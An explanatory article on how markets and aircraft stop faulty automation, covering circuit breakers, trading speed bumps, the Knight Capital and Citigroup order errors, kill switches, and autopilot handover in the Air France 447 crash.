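Exchanges later changed how they set a stock's first reference price when it does not trade in the opening auction, and Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses then fell by more than 75 percent. The price limits on individual stocks do seem to help overall. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* that large price moves that quickly reversed were rarer under the limits than before exchanges had any such safeguard.

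### Halts in 2025 and 2026

Stock markets around the world fell in April 2025 after the United States announced new tariffs. The S&P 500 lost about 6 percent on April 4, which was too little to trigger a halt. Before the market opened on April 8, the Indonesia Stock Exchange raised its first threshold for a halt from 5 to 8 percent. Its main index fell about 9 percent as soon as trading began, and the exchange stopped trading for 30 minutes.

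Most of the recent evidence comes from South Korea. Its exchange halts trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the main share index, falls 8 percent. The halt of June 26, 2026 was the fifth that year and only the eleventh ever, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). By November 6 the year's count had reached ten or eleven, depending on the news outlet, according to International Business Times Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*.

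The halts had no consistent result. On March 9 the KOSPI's decline eased after the halt, and by 2:30 p.m. the index was down 6.5 percent, according to The Financial News (2026). On June 23 selling continued when trading resumed, and the fall reached nearly 10 percent, according to DSIJ's *KOSPI Trading Halted for 20 Minutes*. On November 6 trading halted at 9:03 a.m., minutes after the open, and the index closed down 6 percent.

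South Korea also has a rule that stops only machines. Under the "sidecar", a move of at least 5 percent in KOSPI 200 futures that lasts a minute suspends program trading (orders that computers place for many stocks at once) in the direction of the move for five minutes. Individual investors can still place ordinary orders. By late September 2026 this had happened 49 times on the KOSPI that year, compared with 26 times in 2008, according to Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*

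Korea's sidecar has not reliably stopped large falls. On July 28 and 29 it suspended program selling, but losses deepened until the circuit breaker halted the whole market (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). Critics told Lee that investors may rush to place orders before the suspension, the magnet effect, and that unfilled orders build up during it. The economist Shin Se-don replied that the market had overheated and some correction was inevitable. The United States scrapped its sidecar in 1999.

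### The IEX speed bump

Other exchanges constantly slow trading machines by amounts too small for a person to notice. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays each incoming order by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending it through 38 miles of coiled optical fiber. The delay protects pegged orders, whose prices the exchange adjusts as the market moves.

Suppose the best bid for a stock is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, and an investor has a standing order on IEX to buy at the midpoint, $10.01. Prices then drop on other exchanges, and the midpoint becomes $9.99. A fast firm that sees the drop first will try to sell to the investor at the outdated $10.01. IEX's computers receive other exchanges' prices without the added delay, so they change the investor's order to $9.99 while the firm's order is still in the fiber.

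An ordinary order with a fixed price gets no such help. If its owner tries to cancel it, the cancellation spends the same 350 microseconds in the fiber as the fast firm's order, so whichever enters the fiber first still reaches the exchange first. In 2020 the SEC let IEX offer another type of order, whose price adjusts automatically when a formula predicts that the market price is about to change.

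Edwin Hu, then an SEC economist, studied IEX's 2016 conversion from a private trading venue to an exchange and found no sign that the delay had harmed the wider market. IEX handles only a few percent of US trading, so a large effect in either direction would have been surprising.

From 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha held up for 1 to 3 milliseconds orders that would trade immediately, but exempted certain orders that only added to the order book. This gave firms time to withdraw standing orders when they saw large trades elsewhere. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), by Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues, found that the delay raised trading costs across the Canadian market. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), by Bank of Canada researchers, found no evidence of a market-wide effect on costs.

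### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They compared the E-mini with a fund that tracks the same index, the S&P 500. When one price moves first, a fast firm can profit by trading the other before it catches up. As firms spent heavily on speed, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each hardly changed and still went to the fastest firm.

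The three economists blame continuous trading, in which an exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive. When news makes a standing order outdated, its owner tries to cancel it while many other firms try to trade against it, and one of them usually succeeds before the owner can cancel. Firms protect themselves by quoting worse prices to everyone.

Under the proposal, the exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then match them all at a single price. Suppose one firm is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals. Its lead matters only if the news arrives in the last moments before an auction, when the firm can still act and the others cannot. The chance of that is

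10 microseconds ÷ 100,000 microseconds = 1 in 10,000

When several firms reach the same auction with the same news, they have to compete on price, so the owner of an outdated order gets a fairer deal. Aquilina and colleagues measured races on the London Stock Exchange and estimated that ending them would cut the cost of trading there by 17 percent. This saving is hypothetical because London had not adopted such a reform.

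These delays make competition between machines fairer, but they are too short for a person to review an order. Someone who takes a second to react would need a delay almost 3,000 times as long as IEX's, and an exchange with 100-millisecond auctions would hold ten auctions in that second. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020, but even that interval was no longer than CME's pause in 2010.

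## Why did Knight Capital need 45 minutes to stop its own orders?

Market-wide halts and price bands respond to prices, so one firm's faulty program may trade for a long time without setting them off. The firm itself has to stop the program. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to do that and eventually lost more than $460 million. Senior staff saw unwanted positions building up as soon as the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight also had no automatic limit to stop the orders and no rule about when to disconnect.

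### Old code on one server

The fault lay in a router called SMARS, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings. SMARS split each incoming order (the parent order) into smaller child orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 each. Without a count of the shares it has traded, such a router cannot detect when the parent order is complete.

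Knight's order router, SMARS, had an old feature called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

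In 2012 Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part in an upcoming NYSE program for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code in stages on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and no one noticed the mistake. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

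The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1. Knight had received some orders for early trading, and an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled." It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. They mentioned the router and the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. No one used them to find the fault before or after the market opened.

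At 9:30 the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass that information to SMARS.

### A repair that spread the fault

The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account, the 33 Account, which also held positions from other sources, so it was hard to work out what was filling it. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades. It gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

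Knight relied mainly on its technology staff, who looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a reasonable guess, since the trouble had started on the new code's first day of use. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which, without the new code, activated Power Peg on those servers too.

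Knight's staff could have stopped the orders by disconnecting the router, without first understanding the fault. That would also have interrupted valid customer orders, which may be why they tried to fix the fault first. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### The cost per minute

The SEC counted more than 4 million orders, sent in an attempt to fill just 212 customer orders. Over 45 minutes, that gives:

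4,000,000 orders ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,500 orders per second

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million per minute

The second figure is only an average, and the last ten minutes may have cost much more than the first ten. The orders probably came faster once the fault had spread to more servers, and Knight's own trading was moving prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume. The loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of the positions it had taken by mistake, so no one could have known the full cost when the orders stopped.

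### Checks before an order leaves the firm

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but nothing connected that limit to the router. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Together, these positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router in about one second, and at a tenth of that rate, in less than ten seconds.

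US law already required automatic limits of this kind. Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, a broker's controls must reject an order that would take the broker or a customer past a preset capital or credit threshold. The controls must also reject orders that have an inappropriate price or size or appear to be duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Brokers had to comply with the first parts of the rule from July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure.

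Knight's order router, SMARS, sent too many orders, and a control that compared the orders leaving it with those entering it could have detected this. A limit on the size of each order would not have helped, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. Most of Knight's checks against erroneous orders came before SMARS, which then multiplied the orders. An effective check needs a gateway, a single point that every action must pass through and where a control can block it. For Knight, that point had to come after SMARS.

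*Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (SEC staff, 2014) allows brokers to check an order by hand only if people also handle it entirely by hand, for example by writing it on a paper ticket and trading it on the exchange floor. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the checks must be automatic. Brokers choose their own thresholds, but they should be able to show how each one meaningfully limits their exposure.

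Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

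### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London made a much larger error, and automatic limits stopped only part of it. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the order form's field for quantity, measured in units of a share index, instead of the field for value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the form created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

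The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader then missed the error. The trader looked at a field that normally showed the total value of the orders. Its price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

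At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a bank regulator, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest concerned soft blocks, which the trader overrode all at once without reading the whole list. A second window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

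| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader canceled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken orders by value before anyone noticed the mistake. Most of the other orders passed because the main limit was $2 billion per stock and the average order was about $1.3 billion. No hard block limited the total value of the orders. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, and the FCA found that a similar one in London would have stopped all the orders.

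The algorithm that received the orders also limited the damage, because it divided them into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. By the time the trader canceled them at 9:10:30, it had sold only $1.4 billion of the $189 billion it received. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined the bank a total of about £61.6 million.

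Most of the time Citigroup took to correct its error passed before anyone noticed it. At 9:07 the trader saw an unexpected and fast-growing position on a risk display, went back to the order system and found the error. Cancelling the order took another three and a half minutes and several attempts.

Two monitoring teams should have noticed sooner. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders, even while it was calling trading desks to find out why the market had fallen. The other used software that filtered out most of the alerts, and reported the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader canceled the orders.

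### Warnings and blocks

A warning only helps if someone reads it, understands it and acts in time, whereas a block stops the order even if no one is paying attention. Knight's 97 emails and Citigroup's 284 alerts contained useful information, but they did not stop any orders. The PRA wrote that Citigroup's traders could easily "click through" the pop-up warnings. A long list also makes it harder to find the warning that matters. At Citigroup, the soft block on the total value appeared at the bottom of the list, and its message gave no figure because the price feed was down.

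A block works only if its limit is well chosen. Eleven days after the error, Citigroup began blocking groups of orders in London worth more than $4 billion in total. This would have stopped the $444 billion mistake, but it would still let through an order almost 70 times as large as the trader had intended. A tighter limit would catch more mistakes but also stop more legitimate orders, so firms are tempted to loosen it. For example, one of Citigroup's controls suspended orders when a stock's price moved by 5 percent. The firm raised this threshold to 15 percent during the volatile markets of March 2020 and did not review it until after the 2022 error.

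Sometimes a firm has a good reason to send an order that it has blocked. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, lets firms that trade by algorithm release a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorize it, so the trader cannot release it alone.

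RTS 6 requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Once an algorithm has applied the same strategy a set number of times, the system must also shut off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This limit could have stopped Power Peg even if no one had understood what it was doing.

The regulation also requires alerts within five seconds of unexpected trading activity. At Knight's average pace, the router would have sent about 7,500 orders in that time. An alert can help staff decide what to do, but a block has to limit the damage until they act.

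### Kill switches and cancel-on-disconnect

For faults that get past the blocks, RTS 6 requires "kill functionality," the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at any or all of its trading venues. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm with several trading systems does not need one button for all of them, but that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders at once. RTS 6 also requires firms to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets them stop one faulty program without shutting down everything else.

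Exchanges and brokers can have kill switches too. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry group FIA, describes a control that blocks a participant's new orders and usually cancels its standing ones. A broker can use such a switch to stop a customer, and FIA recommends that the customer not be able to override the broker's decision.

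The NYSE offers optional limits that can trigger automatically. A firm chooses its limits and decides in advance whether a breach should send a notification, block new orders or cancel standing orders, according to an exchange filing published by the SEC. Every order passes through the checks whether or not a firm sets limits, so firms gain no speed by not setting them. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2023) reports that the exchange expected the checks to add much less than a microsecond.

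These limits cover only orders on the exchange itself. A firm that trades in many places, as Knight did, could stay below the limit on each exchange and still build up a dangerous total, so it also needs its own limit.

With cancel-on-disconnect, an exchange monitors its connection to a firm, for example by checking for regular signals from the firm's system, and tries to cancel all standing orders from that session if the connection fails. This may be the only automatic way to remove the orders if the firm's whole network is down. It would not have triggered at Knight because the firm's router remained connected throughout.

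FIA wants cancel-on-disconnect to be optional because canceling orders can add risk. Suppose a firm has bought futures and has a standing order to sell the matching shares. If the exchange cancels the sell order, the firm loses its planned protection against a fall in prices.

FIA regards kill switches as a last resort and suggests they may be redundant where traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate checks before each trade. But firms can be wrong about whether their checks are adequate. Knight's compliance staff thought theirs were, and Citigroup used a block in New York that it had not introduced in London. A kill switch is still useful for faults that no one planned for, as long as staff know when to use it.

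### The positions that remain

A kill switch cancels only orders that have not yet traded. Exchanges can cancel completed trades, but only in limited circumstances. When Knight's router stopped, the firm held unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold shares it did not own in 74 others and would have to buy them back. A firm in this situation can trade quickly and push prices against itself, or trade slowly and risk prices moving against it while it waits.

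Knight's purchases and sales were nearly equal in value, so if the whole market had risen or fallen, its gains and losses would have largely canceled out. Much of the loss probably came from individual stocks whose prices Knight's own orders had distorted. The total loss was about 7 cents for every dollar of unwanted positions.

Stopping its program therefore does not make a trading firm completely safe. A kill switch that blocks every order also prevents the firm from reducing its positions. FIA notes that some switches block orders that increase risk but still allow those that reduce it. RTS 6 requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a disruption, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

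Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident. The losses made it hard for Knight to meet the capital requirements for brokers. In July 2013 its parent company combined with another firm, GETCO.

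## What happens when an autopilot hands control back to the pilots?

Pilots must start flying the aircraft as soon as its autopilot stops. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, still had time after the company's router stopped to decide what to do with the shares it had bought.

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold the height, heading or route the pilots have selected. It usually works alongside autothrust, which controls engine power. A flight director displays steering guidance as crossbars, which a pilot can follow when flying by hand.

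Either pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a button or, on many aircraft, by pushing hard on the controls (about 25 pounds of force on some types). The autopilot can also disconnect by itself, and *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists system failures, sensor failures and unusual accelerations as reasons. Pilots therefore tend to get control back when something else is already wrong. While flying by hand, they have to work out what has failed, which instruments are still correct and which automatic protections they have lost.

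An autopilot can also hide a growing problem. If more ice builds up on one wing than on the other, the autopilot may keep the wings level by applying more and more control input until it reaches its limit. The pilots may notice nothing until it disconnects and the aircraft rolls.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, had left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m. (Universal Time). The two copilots had about 6,500 and 2,900 hours, and the less experienced one was flying. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the next minutes from the flight recorders.

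| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Ice crystals have probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and autothrust disconnect. The copilot takes over and pulls the nose up, and the stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | The left airspeed display is correct again. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and has lost about 50 knots. |
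| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling up. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three airspeed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft soon peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
| About 2:12:17 | The copilot pushes the nose down. The speeds become valid and the stall warning returns. |
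| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board. |

The left display gave wrong speeds for only 29 seconds, and all three displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed relied on setting a known pitch (the angle of the nose above the horizon) and a known engine thrust. The aircraft had been cruising steadily with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. The copilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the climb used up the speed the aircraft needed to stay in the air.

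A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. It then loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In normal operation, the A330's flight computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. After the speed readings failed, the computers switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which warns of a stall but doesn't prevent it.

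### What the crew could understand

The copilots understood part of the problem quickly. One of them reported the loss of the airspeed readings and recognized the change to alternate law. He then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. Later they could see their altitude falling, but neither they nor the captain ever identified the stall.

BEA concluded that the cockpit gave the pilots little help. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but no message made this clear to the crew. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and came back, and at times their guidance may have made the copilot think that pulling up was correct. The aircraft's attitude was also confusing. In the last recorded moment, its nose pointed 16 degrees above the horizon, yet it was descending at an angle of about 45 degrees.

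The stall warning was correct at first. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds as the aircraft approached and entered the stall, but the crew did not lower the nose. BEA suggested several reasons: the pilots had rarely heard the warning in training, the two short warnings at the start may have seemed false, and the pilots may have mistaken the shaking of a stall for a sign of flying too fast.

After that, the stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed drops below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and switch the warning off, presumably because the designers did not expect such a low reading in flight. At AF447's extreme angle, the measured speed fell below that threshold and the warning stopped, although the stall had become worse. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. A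 pilot who judged by the warning alone would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended the stall.

### How automation affects awareness and skill

One accident cannot show how often pilots struggle in this way, or why. Mica Endsley, who developed the three-part account of situation awareness, and Esin Kiris studied the out-of-the-loop problem in an experiment. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that helped with the decisions, and then made the program fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people probably lost awareness because they had gone from actively working on the task to passively watching it. People who kept more control lost less awareness.

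*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a follow-up experiment in which 30 people performed a simulated control task at several levels of automation. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, as long as the computer worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

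Airline pilots have far more training than the participants in most laboratory studies. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. Each pilot flew a full simulator with different amounts of automation, while a copilot who was part of the experiment followed instructions but gave no advice.

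Most of the 16 pilots could still hold a course, speed and altitude by hand, though only two said they even sometimes practiced with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks of flying. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot must abandon the landing if the runway is not in sight, and three descended below the permitted minimum height.

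Casner and colleagues also blocked the simulator's pressure sensors, so that every airspeed display was wrong in the same way. The fault on Air France 447 was similar, except that its displays disagreed with each other. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 flew until the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of a stall. Half the pilots had at most two of these warnings, and the other half had 4 to 13. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, which the Air France copilot did not do, but only five added thrust.

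About every two minutes, the experimenters had asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often also had more stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots lose diagnostic skill when they stop following what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 people cannot rule out other explanations, such as that pilots with weaker skills may also find it harder to concentrate. The setup was also harsher than most real flights, because the experimenters had turned off the system that identifies instrument failures.

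### Startle and surprise

Researchers distinguish startle, a physical stress reaction to a sudden threat, from surprise, the mental effort of dealing with something that doesn't fit one's expectations. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) studied surprise in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* by giving 20 airline pilots the same simulated stall twice. A tailwind cut airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and the simulator secretly adjusted the trim to raise the nose.

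The pilots knew roughly when one of the stalls would come. To make the other a surprise, the experimenters said they were testing illusions of movement, then asked the pilots to look away from the flight displays and rate how sick they felt. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. All of them had practiced recoveries in the same simulator shortly before, so lack of recent practice cannot explain the difference. Looking away may explain part of it, because it also delayed them.

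In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly eight scenarios, including a lightning strike, an engine failure and a false stall alarm. While flying, the pilots heard numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. Pilots who reported more startle answered more slowly, but the researchers found no significant link with surprise. This doesn't contradict the stall experiment, which tested whether pilots could recall the right procedure for an unexpected situation, while the number task measured how much attention they could spare.

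### The response times that certification assumes

Regulators have to decide how much time to allow for all this when they approve an autopilot. The US certification rule (eCFR) requires that a malfunction not create a hazardous deviation from the flight path if the pilot starts to correct the fault "within a reasonable period of time."

The FAA's guidance turns that phrase into seconds. During certification, testers introduce a fault, wait for the time a pilot would need to recognize it, wait again for the pilot's reaction time, and only then begin the recovery. For a hardover, a fault that suddenly drives a control to its limit, the usual minimum times are:

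| Phase of flight | Recognition | Reaction | Total before recovery begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent or holding | 1 second | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Maneuvering | 1 second | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Approach | 1 second | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Final part of landing, below about 80 feet | 1 second | None | 1 second |

The assumed reaction time is longest in cruise, because pilots are less likely to be watching closely then. Allowing for a pilot's reaction time means limiting how fast a faulty autopilot can roll the aircraft. In a turn, a fault should not bank the aircraft beyond 60 degrees before the pilot recovers. If the turn starts at a bank of 30 degrees and recovery begins after two seconds, the fault may add at most 30 degrees, or an average of 15 degrees per second. The real limit is a little lower, because the aircraft keeps rolling for a moment after the pilot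 reacts.

The FAA also limits how close to the ground pilots may use the autopilot. On an approach without precise vertical guidance, if a single failure can disturb the flight path, the minimum height is typically 50 feet or twice the height the aircraft loses in the worst fault, whichever is greater. If the aircraft loses 60 feet before the pilot recovers, the minimum would be 120 feet.

It is harder to estimate when pilots will notice a slow fault, because they may not feel it. According to the guidance, designers can assume that an altitude alarm will reveal a drift up or down in cruise, but a slow sideways movement may go unnoticed for a significant time unless the aircraft has an alarm for excessive bank.

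### Do real crews respond in time?

The evidence suggests that crews often begin to act within the assumed times but may not do the right thing. On Air France 447, the copilot reacted well within three seconds and made the situation worse, although the flight was not a test of these times because its autopilot disconnected as designed instead of steering the aircraft wrongly. Boeing relied on a similar assumption about the 737 MAX, whose crews did not respond as it expected.

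Pilots can also be slow to react. Martin, Murray and Bates, in *The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events*, describe an accident in which the autothrottle had reduced thrust to idle. The captain took over but left the thrust at idle for another nine seconds, three times the longest reaction time in the FAA's guidance, and could not recover from the stall. They suggest that startle may have contributed. Landman and colleagues cite experiments in which pilots took longer to respond when an event was unexpected or came with a startling stimulus. A test pilot who knows that a fault is coming can measure how the aircraft behaves after four seconds, but this does not show that an unprepared crew will respond within that time.

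The allowance works best for faults with an obvious remedy. If the autopilot suddenly rolls the aircraft, for example, the pilot can disconnect it and level the wings without knowing what went wrong. The allowance is much less suitable for misleading instruments, because the pilot has to diagnose the problem before knowing which way to move the controls.

### Better training

The experiments suggest that airlines would not solve the problem just by letting pilots fly by hand more often. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study sometimes practiced with the autopilot off and the flight director on, so they worked the controls while a computer still calculated where to steer. Casner and colleagues therefore recommend some practice without the flight director, and more frequent practice in navigation and in diagnosing failures. Pilots could do some of this practice on an ordinary computer, which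 is much cheaper than a full simulator.

What pilots practice also matters. All three Air France pilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but BEA found that they had not trained for the problem at high altitude. In the 747 study, pilots who said they sometimes practiced with puzzling instruments did no better than the others, possibly because airlines repeat a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those cases without getting better at diagnosing new ones.

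Trainers disagree about whether pilots should let a simulated stall develop before they recover. Letting it develop would teach them what a stall feels like, but it might also teach them to ignore a warning. In a simulator study of 40 airline pilots, Landman (2023) compared pilots who practiced this way with pilots who responded at once, and concluded that experiencing a stall as it develops improved later performance. The pilots who let the stall develop were better at recognizing the signs of a stall, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the evidence for that benefit is weak.

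Pilots can also learn a routine for the first moments after a shock. The Dutch aerospace institute NLR developed one with the airline KLM and put 40 of the airline's pilots through a training session. Such a routine takes a few seconds, which a crew in steady cruise can usually spare, but the delay could be dangerous close to the ground.

### Earlier and clearer warnings

Designers can also make the handover less sudden. The FAA recommends "bark before bite", an alert that comes well before the autopilot reaches its limits. If the autopilot is holding a steady roll input against ice or uneven thrust, the alert gives pilots time to put their hands on the controls and disconnect it themselves. The FAA based this advice on cases where crews didn't know how much the autopilot was compensating and lost control when it disengaged.

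An early warning works for problems that build up gradually, but there is little time for one when several speed sensors fail within seconds, as they did on Air France 447. Designers could instead leave part of the automation running, which fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people stay more aware when they share the work. But partial automation can also cause problems. During missed approaches in the 747 study, pilots who steered by hand while the autothrottle controlled the engines strayed from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with only 2 of 32 when they controlled the thrust themselves and had no flight director.

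The FAA also warns that a busy crew may not notice that the automation has changed mode if only the text on a display changes. It recommends an additional alert when missing the change could be dangerous. But too many alerts teach pilots to disregard them. After the Air France accident, BEA made recommendations on the cockpit as well as on training. It asked regulators to consider adding a visual stall warning to the audible one, and to review how the warning works at very low measured speeds and when the flight director's crossbars should return after they disappear. These proposals address what confused the crew, but an investigation of one accident can't show how much they would help other crews.

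### Flying with fewer pilots

Some in the aviation industry want to use automation to reduce the number of pilots at the controls. The European regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of two ways to do this. In extended minimum crew operations, two pilots handle takeoff and landing, but one rests for part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole way.

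Rutten, Zon and Roelen published the results in June 2025 in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe as two in present cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). This does not prove that one pilot is unsafe, but regulators normally expect the supporters of a change to show that it is safe. The risks included a pilot falling ill or asleep, and the lack of a colleague to check for mistakes, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

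EASA has paused its work on the rules. Before it reconsiders them, it wants cockpits that can help manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, doubts that any automation could make up for the missing pilot. It has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but its view of present cockpits agrees with the study's.

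Air France 447 offers evidence for both sides. Two pilots were at the controls, and the second noticed the climb and told the first to descend, but the aircraft still crashed. With only one pilot at the controls, no one would have questioned the climb until a resting colleague arrived. On that flight, the copilot began calling the captain at 2:10:50, and the captain returned about 52 seconds later. By then the aircraft had stalled, and the stall warning was about to stop.

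## Which aircraft systems act without waiting for the pilot?

Giving control back to the pilots does not help if they are unconscious, confused or out of time, so designers have built some systems that act on their own and one that tells the crew exactly what to do and relies on them to do it within seconds. These systems must be right about when to act, because the pilots have little time to correct a mistake. They differ in how much they may do and whether a pilot can overrule them.

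### Hard and soft limits

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. On modern airliners, computers carry the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces, so they can also limit what those inputs do. Airbus uses hard limits, which prevent a stall and stop the pilot from banking the aircraft beyond 67 degrees. Boeing uses soft limits. On a 777, the control wheel starts to push back at a bank of about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can go further.

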